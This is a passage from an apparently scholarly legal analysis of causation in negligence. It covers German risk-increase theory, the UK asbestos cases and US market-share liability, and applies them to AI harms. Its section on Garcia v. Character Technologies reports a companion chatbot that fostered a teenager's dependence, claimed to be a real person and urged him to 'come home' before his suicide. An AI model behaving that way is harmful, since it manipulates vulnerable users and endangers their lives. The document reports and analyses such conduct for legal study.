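In the most disputed German case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1957, a lorry driver overtook a cyclist at about 25 kilometres an hour and left a gap of 75 centimetres, half of what the traffic rules required. The cyclist, who was very drunk, took fright, pulled sharply to the left and died under the trailer's rear wheels. An expert thought that the accident would probably have happened in the same way even if the driver had left enough room. The court had to give the driver the benefit of the doubt, so it did not hold him responsible for the death.

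Claus Roxin, a criminal law scholar, proposed a different rule in 1962. Under his risk-increase theory, a careless person is responsible for a death if the carelessness raised the risk of it, unless the death would certainly have happened anyway or it is doubtful whether the carelessness raised the risk at all. Overtaking too closely clearly raised the risk, so Roxin would have convicted the driver without requiring proof that careful driving would have saved the cyclist.

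Suppose that overtaking such cyclists with enough room kills eight in every 1,000, and overtaking too closely kills ten. If passing closely saves nobody who would otherwise have died, eight of the ten deaths would have happened anyway. Under Roxin's rule, the driver who passes too closely is responsible in all ten cases, because nobody can identify the two extra deaths, while under the prevailing rule the driver is responsible in none. Heinrich (2025), in a worksheet for law students, records the criticism that the prevailing rule lets off too many careless people, since a court can seldom be certain that careful conduct would have made a difference.

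Critics of Roxin say that he turns an offence of causing death into one of endangering life, because the prosecution only has to prove that the defendant increased the danger. His supporters reply that responsibility for a death always rests on some danger the person created, and that offences of harm still require somebody to have died. This requirement keeps the two kinds of offence separate, but it doesn't show that the extra danger killed this cyclist, and on the figures above it probably did not.

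Critics also say the theory shifts doubt onto the accused. In Heinrich's version, the driver has to prove with certainty that the cyclist would have died anyway. Hefendehl's version is milder, since any doubt about whether the risk increased still helps the driver. Supporters argue that the benefit of the doubt applies only to facts, while the required connection between carelessness and death is a question of law. But the German code punishes people who cause death through negligence, and critics read those words as requiring that careful conduct would have saved the victim. Supporters also claim that nobody can divide a risk into permitted and forbidden parts, so the driver created a single, wholly forbidden risk. This is their weakest argument, because the risk is easy to divide whenever the two death rates are known.

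Ingeborg Puppe, a criminal lawyer at Bonn, criticises the prevailing rule for a different reason, which is that the result depends on which lawful alternative the court chooses. In *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law*, a man drives to work with a broken indicator and stops at a junction, where an inattentive driver hits him from behind. Repairing the indicator would not have prevented the crash, but taking the tram would have. Puppe would look for a true and sufficient explanation of the accident and check whether it needs the careless feature. Here, the explanation needs the car's presence at the junction, but not the broken indicator.

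Puppe's approach also prevents two careless people from escaping responsibility by blaming each other. A driver passed too close to a stationary bus and killed a child who, according to the driver, had run out from behind it without looking. If this was true, the driver could argue that leaving enough room would not have saved the child, and someone defending the child's conduct could argue that looking first would not have helped either. Puppe would hold both responsible because each mistake helps to explain the accident.

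### An overdose as evidence

American courts sometimes treat increased risk as evidence of factual causation. In February 1989, a naval hospital in Connecticut prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz 1,600 milligrams a day of Danocrine, a drug for endometriosis. The approved maximum was half that. She took that dose for a month, then 800 milligrams a day for about two more. In October, doctors diagnosed primary pulmonary hypertension, a fatal lung condition so rare that a national registry recorded only 197 cases between the mid-1980s and 1992. She died at the end of 1991. The government admitted that the prescription was negligent but denied that it had caused her illness, which nobody had previously linked to Danocrine.

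Her husband, who continued the case, had to prove both that the drug caused the illness and that the excess dose was responsible, since an approved dose might have had the same effect. He had no statistics because so few people had ever taken such a high dose. A lung specialist, Richard Matthay, had ruled out the other drugs known to cause the disease, and testified that her symptoms began soon after she started taking Danocrine, as they do in other drug-induced cases. Calabresi thought this was enough to show that the drug caused her illness.

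To connect the illness to the overdose, he relied on a rule he credited to Cardozo and to Roger Traynor of California. If conduct is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. Regulators withhold approval for doses above those tested because larger doses often cause more side effects, both known and unknown. Zuchowicz took more than the approved dose and suffered a side effect. The appeal court also had some direct evidence, because Matthay had blamed the overdose specifically. It upheld damages of just over $1 million.

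The defendant can rebut the inference. Cardozo suggested that the driver of an unlit vehicle in a night-time collision might show that bright street lamps or a full moon had made it visible. In Zuchowicz's case, the government might have produced medical records showing symptoms before her first tablet, or proof that she had taken an appetite suppressant known to cause the disease. Research showing that the disease was equally common at the approved dose would have been a stronger rebuttal, because it would have removed the reason for suspecting the overdose.

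Abraham (2013) calls this "self-proving causation" and regards *Zuchowicz* as its most provocative example. The rule's obvious weakness is that the increase in risk may be small. If an overdose less than doubled the risk, as the careless update behind the stove fires did, it probably did not cause any particular case. Calabresi required a "strong causal link" but did not say how strong. In practice, the rule determines who loses when better evidence is unavailable, and it seems fair that the careless party should lose. The rule is still much less severe than Roxin's theory. If an expert persuaded an American court that the cyclist would probably have died anyway, the claim would fail, whereas Roxin would convict despite that evidence. The rule also still requires but-for proof, which *Fairchild* dispensed with.

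### Wright's objection

Richard Wright, an American tort scholar, argued in 1985 that a raised probability is not an actual cause. A probability describes what a type of conduct tends to lead to, but a claimant has to prove what happened on one occasion. A car without lights is more likely to be hit at night, but the driver who hits it may have been asleep, in which case lights would have made no difference. Under Wright's test, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the injury. Puppe's test is very similar.

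Economists answer that liability exists to influence decisions, and that people must decide before they know what will happen. A developer considering whether to pay for a safety test can change only the probability of harm. For Shavell, the right amount of care therefore depends on its cost and on how much a lack of care adds to expected losses. Ben-Shahar reports that William Landes and Richard Posner went further, arguing that economic analysis could largely dispense with causation. They would treat whoever could have prevented the injury more cheaply as its cause.

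Shavell is more cautious, because he counts the benefit of a precaution only where it would reduce harm. In *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918), the defendant had not done enough to guard against floods, but the flood that came was too severe for proper defences to withstand. Better defences would have helped only against moderate floods, so only moderate floods should count in deciding how much to spend on defences.

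The economists explain why a court might care about probabilities, but not why a defendant who may have injured nobody should compensate this particular claimant. How much that matters depends on how a court uses increased risk. Wright's objection is strong against Roxin, who would hold people responsible without proof that their carelessness made any difference. It is weaker against Zuchowicz, where the court still required but-for causation and treated the increased risk as evidence of it. It hardly affects the limit in Berry, because that limit applies only after a court has found a but-for cause.

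### What skipping monitoring makes more likely

Suppose that a careful developer of the care home's medicine-reminder system would review the past week's reminders every Monday, correct any faults and release the next update on Tuesday. The actual developer has stopped the reviews to save money and releases its updates on Monday. Four residents are later hurt.

| What happened | Would a review have prevented it? | Does skipping reviews make such harm more likely? | Is the developer liable for skipping them? |
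|---|---|---|---|
| The system dropped a resident's evening reminders for five weeks, and she had a stroke | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A screen lit up as Monday's update installed, and startled a passing resident, who fell | Yes, because the update would have come on Tuesday | No | No, if increased risk limits liability |
| An update gave a resident the wrong dose an hour after release | No | Yes, for wrong doses in general | No, unless increased risk replaces but-for proof |
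| A device's battery caught fire and burned a resident | No | No | No |

The fall is like the tree in Berry. Had the review taken place, the resident would have been elsewhere on Tuesday, but somebody else might have been passing the screen then, so the missing review did not make such falls more likely. With the wrong dose, the reverse is true. Skipping reviews makes injuries more likely because dosing errors continue for longer, but no weekly review could have caught this error within an hour. The claimant might do better to argue that the developer should have tested the update before release.

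The inference from Zuchowicz would be most useful where nobody knows when a fault began. Suppose reviews would find any missing-reminder fault within seven days, but without them the fault lasts 70 days, until a family complains. If injuries happen at a steady rate, 90 per cent of them come after the seventh day, so there is a 90 per cent chance that reviews would have prevented any given injury. If families usually complain after ten days, the chance is only 30 per cent, and a court should be reluctant to draw the inference without other evidence.

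A developer with good records could prove the actual date instead of relying on these averages. It would escape liability for skipping reviews if the resident was hurt on the third day, but not if she was hurt on the thirtieth. It might also show that nurses had already compared every reminder with the prescriptions, or that the fault did not appear in the records a reviewer would have read. A developer that kept no records could prove little of this and would probably lose wherever the inference applied.

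The care home may have been careless too. If the developer would have ignored any fault a review found, and the home's staff would have ignored any warning from the developer, each could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. A strict but-for test might then excuse them both. Puppe's answer to the case of the driver and the child is better here, since both failures help explain why the fault continued.

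Monitoring also differs from most precautions because much of its purpose is to find failures that nobody predicted. Approved dose limits have a similar purpose, which is why Calabresi could count unknown side effects among the risks of an overdose. Skipping reviews raises the probability of every harmful fault that lasts long enough to appear in the records, including kinds the developer never imagined. A foreseeability limit might exclude the strangest of these faults, depending on how the court described them. Under section 29 of the Restatement, a claimant could argue that undetected faults in general were the risk that made skipping reviews careless. An increased-risk limit would include even the strangest faults without that argument, and would still exclude the resident's fall on Monday.

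## McGhee, Fairchild and Sindell: increased risk in place of proof

In *Zuchowicz*, the judges used increased risk as evidence that an overdose had caused an illness. For a few kinds of injury, British judges have gone further and accepted increased risk in place of proof of causation.

### Brick dust and oxygen

The rule began with the case of McGhee, who worked in the National Coal Board's brick kilns, where he became covered in dust and sweat. The Board was not to blame for the dust, but it had carelessly failed to provide showers, so he cycled home dirty. He developed dermatitis. Lord Phillips recounts the evidence in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a later UK Supreme Court case in the same line. The medical experts attributed the disease to brick dust and agreed that a shower would have reduced the risk, but they could not say by how much. The disease might have started before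 McGhee left the kiln. No other worker there had ever had dermatitis, and Phillips doubted that another ten or fifteen minutes of exposure to dust came anywhere near doubling the risk.

The House of Lords nevertheless found for him in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972). McGhee could prove that the Board had materially increased his risk of injury, but not that it had materially contributed to the injury itself. Lord Reid could see "no substantial difference" between the two.

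Lord Salmon defended the result with invented figures. Suppose 52 workers in every 100 would get dermatitis even with showers, and 90 without them. The employer could pay nothing, because each sick worker would probably have fallen ill anyway. If the figures were 48 and 60, Salmon thought the employer would have to pay, although it had done much less harm, and he called such results senseless.

His arithmetic was wrong in the second example. Of the 60 workers who fall ill without showers, 48 would have done so anyway, so the probability that the missing showers caused any one case is

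(60 − 48) ÷ 60 = 20 per cent

In the first example it is 38 ÷ 90, or about 42 per cent. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the workers should lose in both examples. Salmon still had good reason to be troubled, because an employer who makes 38 more people in every hundred ill would pay none of them.

The Lords ruled against the claimant in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). He was born three months early, and hospital staff carelessly gave him too much oxygen. He developed an eye condition that blinded him. Excess oxygen can cause it, but doctors also suspect four other conditions common in premature babies, and he had suffered from all of them. The boy had won in the Court of Appeal, where Lord Justice Mustill found for him by reading *McGhee* as a general rule that anyone who carelessly creates a risk of an injury counts as its cause if the injury follows.

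Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson dissented, and the Lords preferred his view. Brick dust had certainly caused McGhee's dermatitis, and the only doubt was whether the dust that a shower would have removed had contributed. In the boy's case, the oxygen might have had nothing to do with his blindness. Browne-Wilkinson said that failing to guard against one of five possible causes was "no evidence as to which of those five caused the injury". Lord Bridge added that *McGhee* had laid down no new principle and that the court had only taken a robust approach to drawing conclusions from the facts.

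### Several employers, one cancer

Bridge's reading lasted fourteen years. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually appears decades after the victim breathed in the dust. Thomas Fox spent up to two years in the 1950s fitting and stripping asbestos lagging for a company called Spousal, work that covered him in dust. He then worked for 34 years in the Liverpool docks, and told his wife that he regularly moved asbestos cargoes there. He died of mesothelioma in 1996. Spousal admitted that it had carelessly exposed him to asbestos dust, but his widow could not show that the dust that killed him came from his work for the company.

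The House of Lords heard her appeal together with two others in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). The Court of Appeal had dismissed all three claims because each defendant could argue that someone else's asbestos had caused the disease. The Lords allowed the appeals. A majority held that *McGhee* had, after all, relaxed the normal test of causation, and that it was enough for each defendant to have materially increased the risk.

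Lord Bingham set out six conditions. The claimant had worked for two employers, both had a duty to protect him from asbestos because of the known risk of mesothelioma, and both had broken it. He had developed the disease, nothing except asbestos at work could realistically have caused it, and science could not show whose asbestos was responsible. Bingham confined his ruling to cases that met all six conditions, but he expected later judges to extend it by analogy. Watthey (2003), in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd & Others*, was already warning commercial and marine insurers that the reasoning might apply wherever the evidence of causation was unclear.

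In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Barker had worked with asbestos for two careless employers, one of them now insolvent, and then carelessly exposed himself to it as a self-employed plasterer. The House of Lords held that he could still use the *Fairchild* rule. Lord Hoffmann thought it irrelevant whether the other exposure came from another wrongdoer, from nature or from the claimant himself.

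The employers won on the other issue, how much they had to pay. Normally, everyone who causes an indivisible injury is liable for all of it, and the claimant can collect the full sum from any of them who can pay. In one of the appeals joined to *Barker*, two insolvent shipbuilders accounted for 83 per cent of a worker's exposure, and two solvent companies for about 8 per cent each. The lower courts had made each solvent company liable for the full sum. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that these defendants were liable for having created a risk, and that a risk is easy to divide even though a tumour is not. Each should therefore pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Rodger disagreed and, according to Kramer (2006), thought dividing liability in this way was inconsistent with *Fairchild* and especially with *McGhee*.

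Parliament reversed that part of the decision within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for carelessly exposing a mesothelioma victim to asbestos is liable for all the damage, even if others also exposed the victim. The section applies only to mesothelioma.

The difference in money can be very large. Suppose a worker with a loss of £200,000 inhaled 60 per cent of his asbestos at company A, which is now insolvent, 30 per cent at company B and 10 per cent at company C.

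| Rule | B pays | C pays | The worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| More-likely-than-not | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| *Barker* | £60,000 | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| Compensation Act 2006 | £150,000 | £50,000 | £200,000 |

(Under the Act, the worker can collect the full £200,000 from either company. The last row assumes that it then recovers a share from the other according to exposure.)

### An 18 per cent increase

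Enid Costello worked for Greif at a factory in Ellesmere Port from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. She had spent little time where the asbestos was worst. The trial judge found that everyone breathes enough asbestos from the general atmosphere to cause 24 cases per million people, and that her work had raised her own risk to 28.39 per million, an increase of 18 per cent. If those figures are right, the chance that Greif's asbestos caused her cancer was

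4.39 ÷ 28.39, or about 15 per cent

The judge dismissed the claim because Greif had not doubled her risk. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the Supreme Court agreed that Greif was liable. The increase in risk only had to be more than trivial, and because the Act applied, Greif had to pay the full damages.

Phillips was puzzled that the courts needed a special rule. In *Barker*, the Lords had divided damages by comparing exposures. He reasoned that if a court can measure each employer's share of the risk, it can also work out whether a particular employer probably caused the disease, and apply the normal rule. He answered that the data on mesothelioma were too poor for that, partly because scientists had abandoned the theory that a single fibre causes it, so several exposures might act together. Rodger argued more generally that statistics about a group show what probably happened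 to its members but cannot establish what happened to one of them. The judges discussed an example in which an unidentified taxi knocks somebody down in a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. Few of them would have held the blue company liable on those numbers alone.

*Durham v BAI* (2012) decided that an employer liable under *Fairchild* is liable for the mesothelioma itself, rather than for creating a risk of it. Employers had insured themselves against diseases that workers contracted during the policy period. Some insurers argued that the policies did not cover *Fairchild* liability because the employer had only created a risk. Phillips accepted the argument, but the other four judges rejected it. Lord Mance pointed out that if the risk itself were the injury, every worker who had ever breathed asbestos could sue. In his view, the law accepts a weaker causal link between the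 employer and the disease. The decision casts doubt on Hoffmann's theory in *Barker*, although courts still divide damages as he proposed when the Act does not apply.

### When courts will relax proof

The conditions have changed a little with each case, but an English claimant now has to show roughly the following:

- The claimant has suffered the injury, since exposure to a risk is not enough.
- The defendant carelessly added more than a trivial amount to this claimant's own risk of it.
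- The injury came from the kind of risk that the defendant created.
- Any rival source of the injury worked in the same way, or substantially the same way.
- Science cannot show which source was responsible, and the claimant has proved everything that anyone could prove.

The fourth condition keeps *Wilsher* outside the rule. In *Barker*, Hoffmann gave another example of a case it excludes, a lung cancer that might have been caused by either asbestos or smoking. The rule can still apply to lung cancer once a court has ruled out smoking. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal accepted that asbestos was the probable cause. The six employers sued had together accounted for about 35 per cent of the exposure, and the court made each pay for its own share.

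The Lords have kept the rule out of most medical cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor carelessly told a patient that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment greatly reduced his chance of survival. A majority refused him damages for the lost chance, and Hoffmann later explained that awarding them would have extended *Fairchild* to the whole of medical negligence.

Canada's rule is narrower still. Joseph Clements was riding an overloaded motorcycle too fast in wet weather, with his wife behind him, when a nail fell out of the rear tyre. The tyre deflated, the bike crashed, and she suffered a severe brain injury. An expert said that the crash would have happened even at a proper speed and weight. The trial judge did not accept this, but he also found that scientific evidence could not prove that a proper speed and weight would have prevented the crash. He held the husband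 liable for contributing to the risk.

The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada in *Clements v. Clements* (2012) called removing the need for proof of causation "a radical step" and ordered a new trial under the normal test. A claimant can rely on increased risk only by showing that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness of a group of defendants, each of whom can blame the others. Mr Clements was the only defendant, and the nail that punctured his motorcycle's tyre was nobody's fault. The court also said the normal test does not require scientific precision, so a judge can infer causation by common sense.

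Costello's family would probably have lost in Canada, because ordinary air was the likeliest source of her cancer. McGhee might have lost too, since he had only one employer, who was not at fault for most of the dust. In *Confusion in Material Contribution*, Mangan criticizes the Canadian court for leaving its "special circumstances" vague and says he cannot tell how it would decide *Wilsher*. His criticism of the wording is fair, but the requirement that a group of negligent defendants caused the harm is clearer than anything in the English cases. It also means that at least one of the defendants who pay caused the harm.

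### Hunters and pill makers

American judges have dealt with the same problem in cases where the culprit was one of a group. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns towards a third man at the same moment, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show who had fired it. Each hunter was 50 per cent likely to have done so, but the normal rule requires more than 50 per cent. California's supreme court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable for all of it.

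That solution works badly when the group is large. Doctors prescribed the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and it later caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. About 300 companies had sold it over 24 years, and by the time the daughters fell ill, few could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. If a daughter sued five of the companies, quite possibly none of them had made her mother's pills.

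In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California court let a daughter sue companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug her mother took. Each company would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made her mother's pills. A company with 20 per cent of sales would pay a fifth of every claim. It would compensate many women it had not harmed, but if 1,000 daughters sued over similar injuries, its total bill would match the damages for the 200 or so injuries it had probably caused. The court confirmed in 1988 that no company had to cover another's share.

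In *Hymowitz v Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court dropped the exception *Sindell* had made for companies that could prove they had not made the pills the mother took. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay damages in proportion to its share of the national market, even if it could show that its pills were a different shape from the mother's. The judges thought such a company would escape liability only by luck, since it had created the same risk for other women. In *Barker*, the House of Lords cited *Sindell* and *Hymowitz* as a model for dividing damages. But *Hymowitz* goes well beyond English law, which requires a defendant at least to have endangered the person suing.

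Few courts have followed Sindell. Illinois and Iowa rejected market-share liability even for DES. American judges have generally not applied it to asbestos, and in 2001 New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns because the guns and the ways their makers sold them differed. Wisconsin did extend a similar rule to lead pigment in paint. According to *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024), courts have asked whether the makers' products were interchangeable and whether the injury appeared long after the victim used them.

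### Second thoughts

The most common complaint about *Fairchild* is that nobody can explain where the rule stops. Hoffmann himself attacked the line between *McGhee* and *Wilsher* in 2002, asking why a worker who had inhaled two kinds of dust, each capable of causing the same cancer, should do worse than one who had inhaled two doses of asbestos. By *Barker* he had decided that he was wrong and that the rule applies only if the two causes work by the same mechanism. This test is easier to apply but isn't obviously fairer, because the blind boy in *Wilsher* had no better means of proving his case than Fox's widow had.

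Phillips suggested a justification in *Sienkiewicz*. Two exposures to the same substance may act together, so a defendant who added to the total may well have contributed something. Causes that work in different ways are more likely to be alternatives, of which only one did the damage. This is a sensible reason for treating asbestos specially, but a much weaker reason for imposing liability where the sources are known to be alternatives.

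The other complaints concern the defendants. Greif probably did not contribute to Costello's cancer, but it paid full damages. In *Barker*, Hoffmann warned that full liability makes each solvent employer a guarantor for the insolvent ones, and that as more companies disappear, claimants will pursue businesses that had less and less to do with the exposure. He pointed to the American asbestos cases, where this had already happened.

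By 2011, several judges regretted the development. Lady Hale found it hard to believe that the judges in *Fairchild* had foreseen that an employer might be liable in full when something else was the more likely cause. Lord Brown saw no logical stopping place between *Fairchild* and Costello's case. As a trial judge in 1985, he had awarded damages to a boy whose hospital had deprived him of a 25 per cent chance of recovery, but the Lords overturned the award. He now concluded that "the law tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril". He said that claimants other than mesothelioma victims should expect little flexibility from the courts. The courts nevertheless applied the rule to lung cancer five years later.

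Bingham had admitted in *Fairchild* that it could be unjust to make an employer pay for a disease it had not caused. He thought it much more unjust to deny a dying worker compensation when his employers had all broken a duty to protect him from that disease. Hale, despite her doubts, understood why Parliament would restore the rule if judges abolished it. Employers had ignored the dangers of asbestos long after they should have known about them.

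Deterrence is another argument for the rule. Bingham pointed out that without the rule, an employer could escape every mesothelioma claim by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to too much asbestos, and could then be as careless as it liked. The California court argued similarly in *Sindell* that liability would encourage drug companies to make safer products. Full liability and liability by shares affect a company's safety spending differently, but either gives it more reason to be careful than a rule under which it never pays.

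Both replies are strongest when everyone who might have caused the injury was careless. One of Fox's employers had certainly harmed him, and if the law had held none of them liable, none would have paid anything for their carelessness. The replies are weaker in Costello's case, where the most likely cause was the air in the street. Under *Barker*'s division of damages, Greif would have paid about 15 per cent, which would have suited her case better than full liability or none.

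### Several models, one injury

Claimants will not need *Fairchild* in many AI accidents, although the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought that courts could extend it to AI. Developers and deployers usually act in sequence, so an injury requires a mistake by both. If a developer's model misreads decimal points, and a hospital leaves out the filter that would have caught the error, the patient would have been safe if either had taken care. Each is a but-for cause, and a court can hold both liable under the ordinary test. *Fairchild* matters when either of two systems could have caused the harm alone.

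An AI case could closely resemble the asbestos cases. Suppose the care home used one company's medicine-reminder system from January to March and a rival's from April to June. Both companies had fine-tuned the same open model, and neither had checked it for doubled doses. The first system told a resident 30 times to take a double dose, and the second told her 10 times. Her kidneys fail in July. Doctors know that a double dose can trigger kidney failure and that the risk rises with each one, but they cannot tell which of the 40 caused hers.

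Every condition on the English list seems to be met. As the Compensation Act covers only mesothelioma, a court would probably divide the damages as in *Barker*, with the first company paying three-quarters and the second a quarter. The companies could raise Phillips's puzzle, since the figures make it 75 per cent likely that the first system was to blame. If a judge relied on those figures alone, the first company would owe everything and the second nothing. The judges in *Sienkiewicz* were mostly reluctant to rely on figures alone, but counts from the resident's own records are much better evidence about her than the number of taxis in a town.

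Now suppose the resident also has diabetes, which damages the kidneys in a different way. If doctors cannot tell whether the diabetes or the drug caused the damage, her case resembles *Wilsher* and she will probably lose. This will happen often, because people who use medical software tend to be ill already. The same difficulty arises whenever an AI system is one of several different kinds of possible cause, as when a crash might be due to a worn brake, a tired driver or a faulty update.

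Courts will also have to decide what counts as the same kind of cause. If a nurse had misread a prescription and given the resident some of the double doses, the drug would have acted on her kidneys in the same way, so the *Fairchild* rule could still apply. But the developer's lawyer might argue that a nurse's slip and a software fault are different mechanisms. In the asbestos cases, the judges looked at what happened inside the body. When the harm is a lost job or a bad investment, there is no bodily process to compare, and a judge could describe two systems as one kind of cause ("wrong advice from a chatbot") or as two. The level of description caused similar trouble in *Hughes* and *Doughty*.

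Missing records are a separate problem, and *Fairchild* is a poor remedy for it. Rodger limited the rule to cases where only science could supply the answer and has not yet done so. Hoffmann said in *Gregg v Scott* that the burden of proof stays the same even if the answer is missing because nobody examined the patient in time. By the same reasoning, a claimant could not use *Fairchild* merely because a developer had deleted the version that caused the damage.

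An older Canadian case that Mangan describes, *Snell v Farrell* (1990), offers a better approach. A surgeon continued an eye operation despite bleeding, and the patient went blind in that eye, though her diabetes might have been the cause. The court held that when the facts lie mainly within the defendant's knowledge, a judge can infer causation from fairly little evidence unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary. This would help many claimants in cases like *Wilsher*, since the developer usually holds the evidence. A developer with good records could still clear itself, as it could under the inference in *Zuchowicz*.

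Lior argues for market-share liability when a victim cannot tell which company's AI was responsible. She sees several similarities with DES. A few large companies dominate the industry, their systems use similar methods, and some injuries may appear only years later, for example after AI-assisted gene editing. Companies also learn from one another's products and follow the same safety standards, which gives them some shared responsibility when a flawed product reaches the public. She adds that market-share liability would encourage companies to document and track what they release.

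The comparison fails on interchangeability, which courts have cared about most. DES was the same drug whoever made it, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it did. AI systems with similar designs can have very different failure rates. Suppose company A has 80 per cent of a market and company B has the other 20 per cent. A's system injures one person per million uses, and B's injures 16. In every five million uses across the market, A injures 4 people and B injures 16. Under a market-share rule, A would pay for 16 of the 20 injuries and B for 4, so the safer company would subsidise the more dangerous one.

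A court could weight each share by the system's failure rate, as Hoffmann suggested for different types of asbestos. But a learning system's failure rate may change with every update, and the court would need to know the rate for the period when the victim was hurt. Most people also know which chatbot or car they were using, so Lior's suggestion is more useful to people who never chose the system, such as someone misidentified by a facial-recognition search who never learns whose software it was.

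Her point about documentation depends on which American rule a court adopts. Under *Sindell*, a company can avoid paying by proving that its system was not involved, so it has a reason to keep accurate records. Under *Hymowitz*, it would have to pay its share even with that proof, so the records would not reduce what it owes.

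## Character.AI and Tesla: how American courts have treated cause in AI cases

The claimants in the two best-known American cases about harm from AI relied on the ordinary rules of causation and did not ask a court to accept increased risk in place of proof. Both cases arose in Florida. The Character.AI case, about a chatbot, ended in a settlement, and the Tesla case, about a car, went to a jury.

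### Garcia: a foreseeable risk, but no finding on cause

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and he spent most of his time with ones based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged affectionate messages with a chatbot, including one from the chatbot with a request to "come home" to it. He killed himself moments later.

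Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had built a chatbot model called LaMDA. She alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety policies, and that Google employees had worried about users reading too much into a chatbot's words. Many of her complaints concerned the app's design, including that it did not confirm users' ages, that its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering, and that many of them insisted they were real people when asked.

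In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all of Garcia's claims to proceed, including negligence, strict product liability and failure to warn. The defendants had argued that they owed Sewell no duty. Under Florida law, a person normally has no duty to prevent another's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital might, and Garcia accepted that nobody had. But Judge Anne Conway found a duty under *McCain* (1992), in which Florida's supreme court held that a duty arises whenever an activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". A later case added that the defendant must be able to control the risk. Conway thought Garcia had alleged enough to meet both conditions, since the complaint repeatedly claimed that the defendants knew the app was dangerous.

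Conway described the harm very broadly, as "inherent risks of harm" from the app, and did not consider whether anyone should have foreseen a suicide. That breadth is acceptable at the duty stage in Florida, where judges look for a broad "zone of risk" and leave the particular injury for later. It would be much too general for the scope stage, where a jury would have had to decide whether suicide was among the dangers that made the design careless.

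Conway said less about causation. The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not said that she monitored her son's use of technology or usually read warnings. In Florida, a claimant who did not read a warning cannot argue that its wording caused the injury. But Conway knew of no rule requiring claimants to say at the start of a case whether they usually read warnings. She found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of the dangers, which is an ordinary but-for argument.

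Conway also held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is another but-for statement, though about the conversations rather than the death. Google remained in the case partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied the underlying model and the computing power. In Florida, a component's maker can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a defective product.

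None of this establishes that the app caused Sewell's death, because nobody had yet given evidence. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the claimant's allegations are true and decide only whether they make a plausible case. At a trial, the defendants could have argued that Sewell's other difficulties explained his death, or that his own act broke the chain of causation, and Conway decided neither point. She also left open whether a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment, a defence that might have defeated much of the claim.

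The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give claimants "false hope". A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, according to the free-speech group FIRE's page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor a higher court will decide what caused Sewell's death.

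A risk-increase test would not have changed Conway's ruling, because Garcia's allegations would have satisfied it too. It could have mattered at a trial, where jurors applying the but-for test would have struggled to say what a troubled 14-year-old would have done without the app. But even an English court would probably have refused to accept proof of increased risk instead, since a mood disorder and a chatbot are different kinds of cause, like the oxygen and the natural conditions in *Wilsher*.

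The inference from *Zuchowicz* would have suited Garcia better if giving a child a chatbot that poses as a lover is careless because the child may come to depend on it and harm himself. Sewell's last messages would have strengthened the inference.

### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

The Tesla case did reach a verdict. One night in April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62, while the car continued to steer. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

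McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at his speed gave him about 11 seconds to react.

Judge Beth Bloom set out Tesla's part in the accident in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on country roads like this one. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm about them or brake. In the three months that McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and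 kept using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict him.

Tesla had also received warnings from outside the company. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that carmakers confine driver-assistance systems to the roads they were designed for. Cadillac already restricted its rival system in this way.

### Was McGee the only cause?

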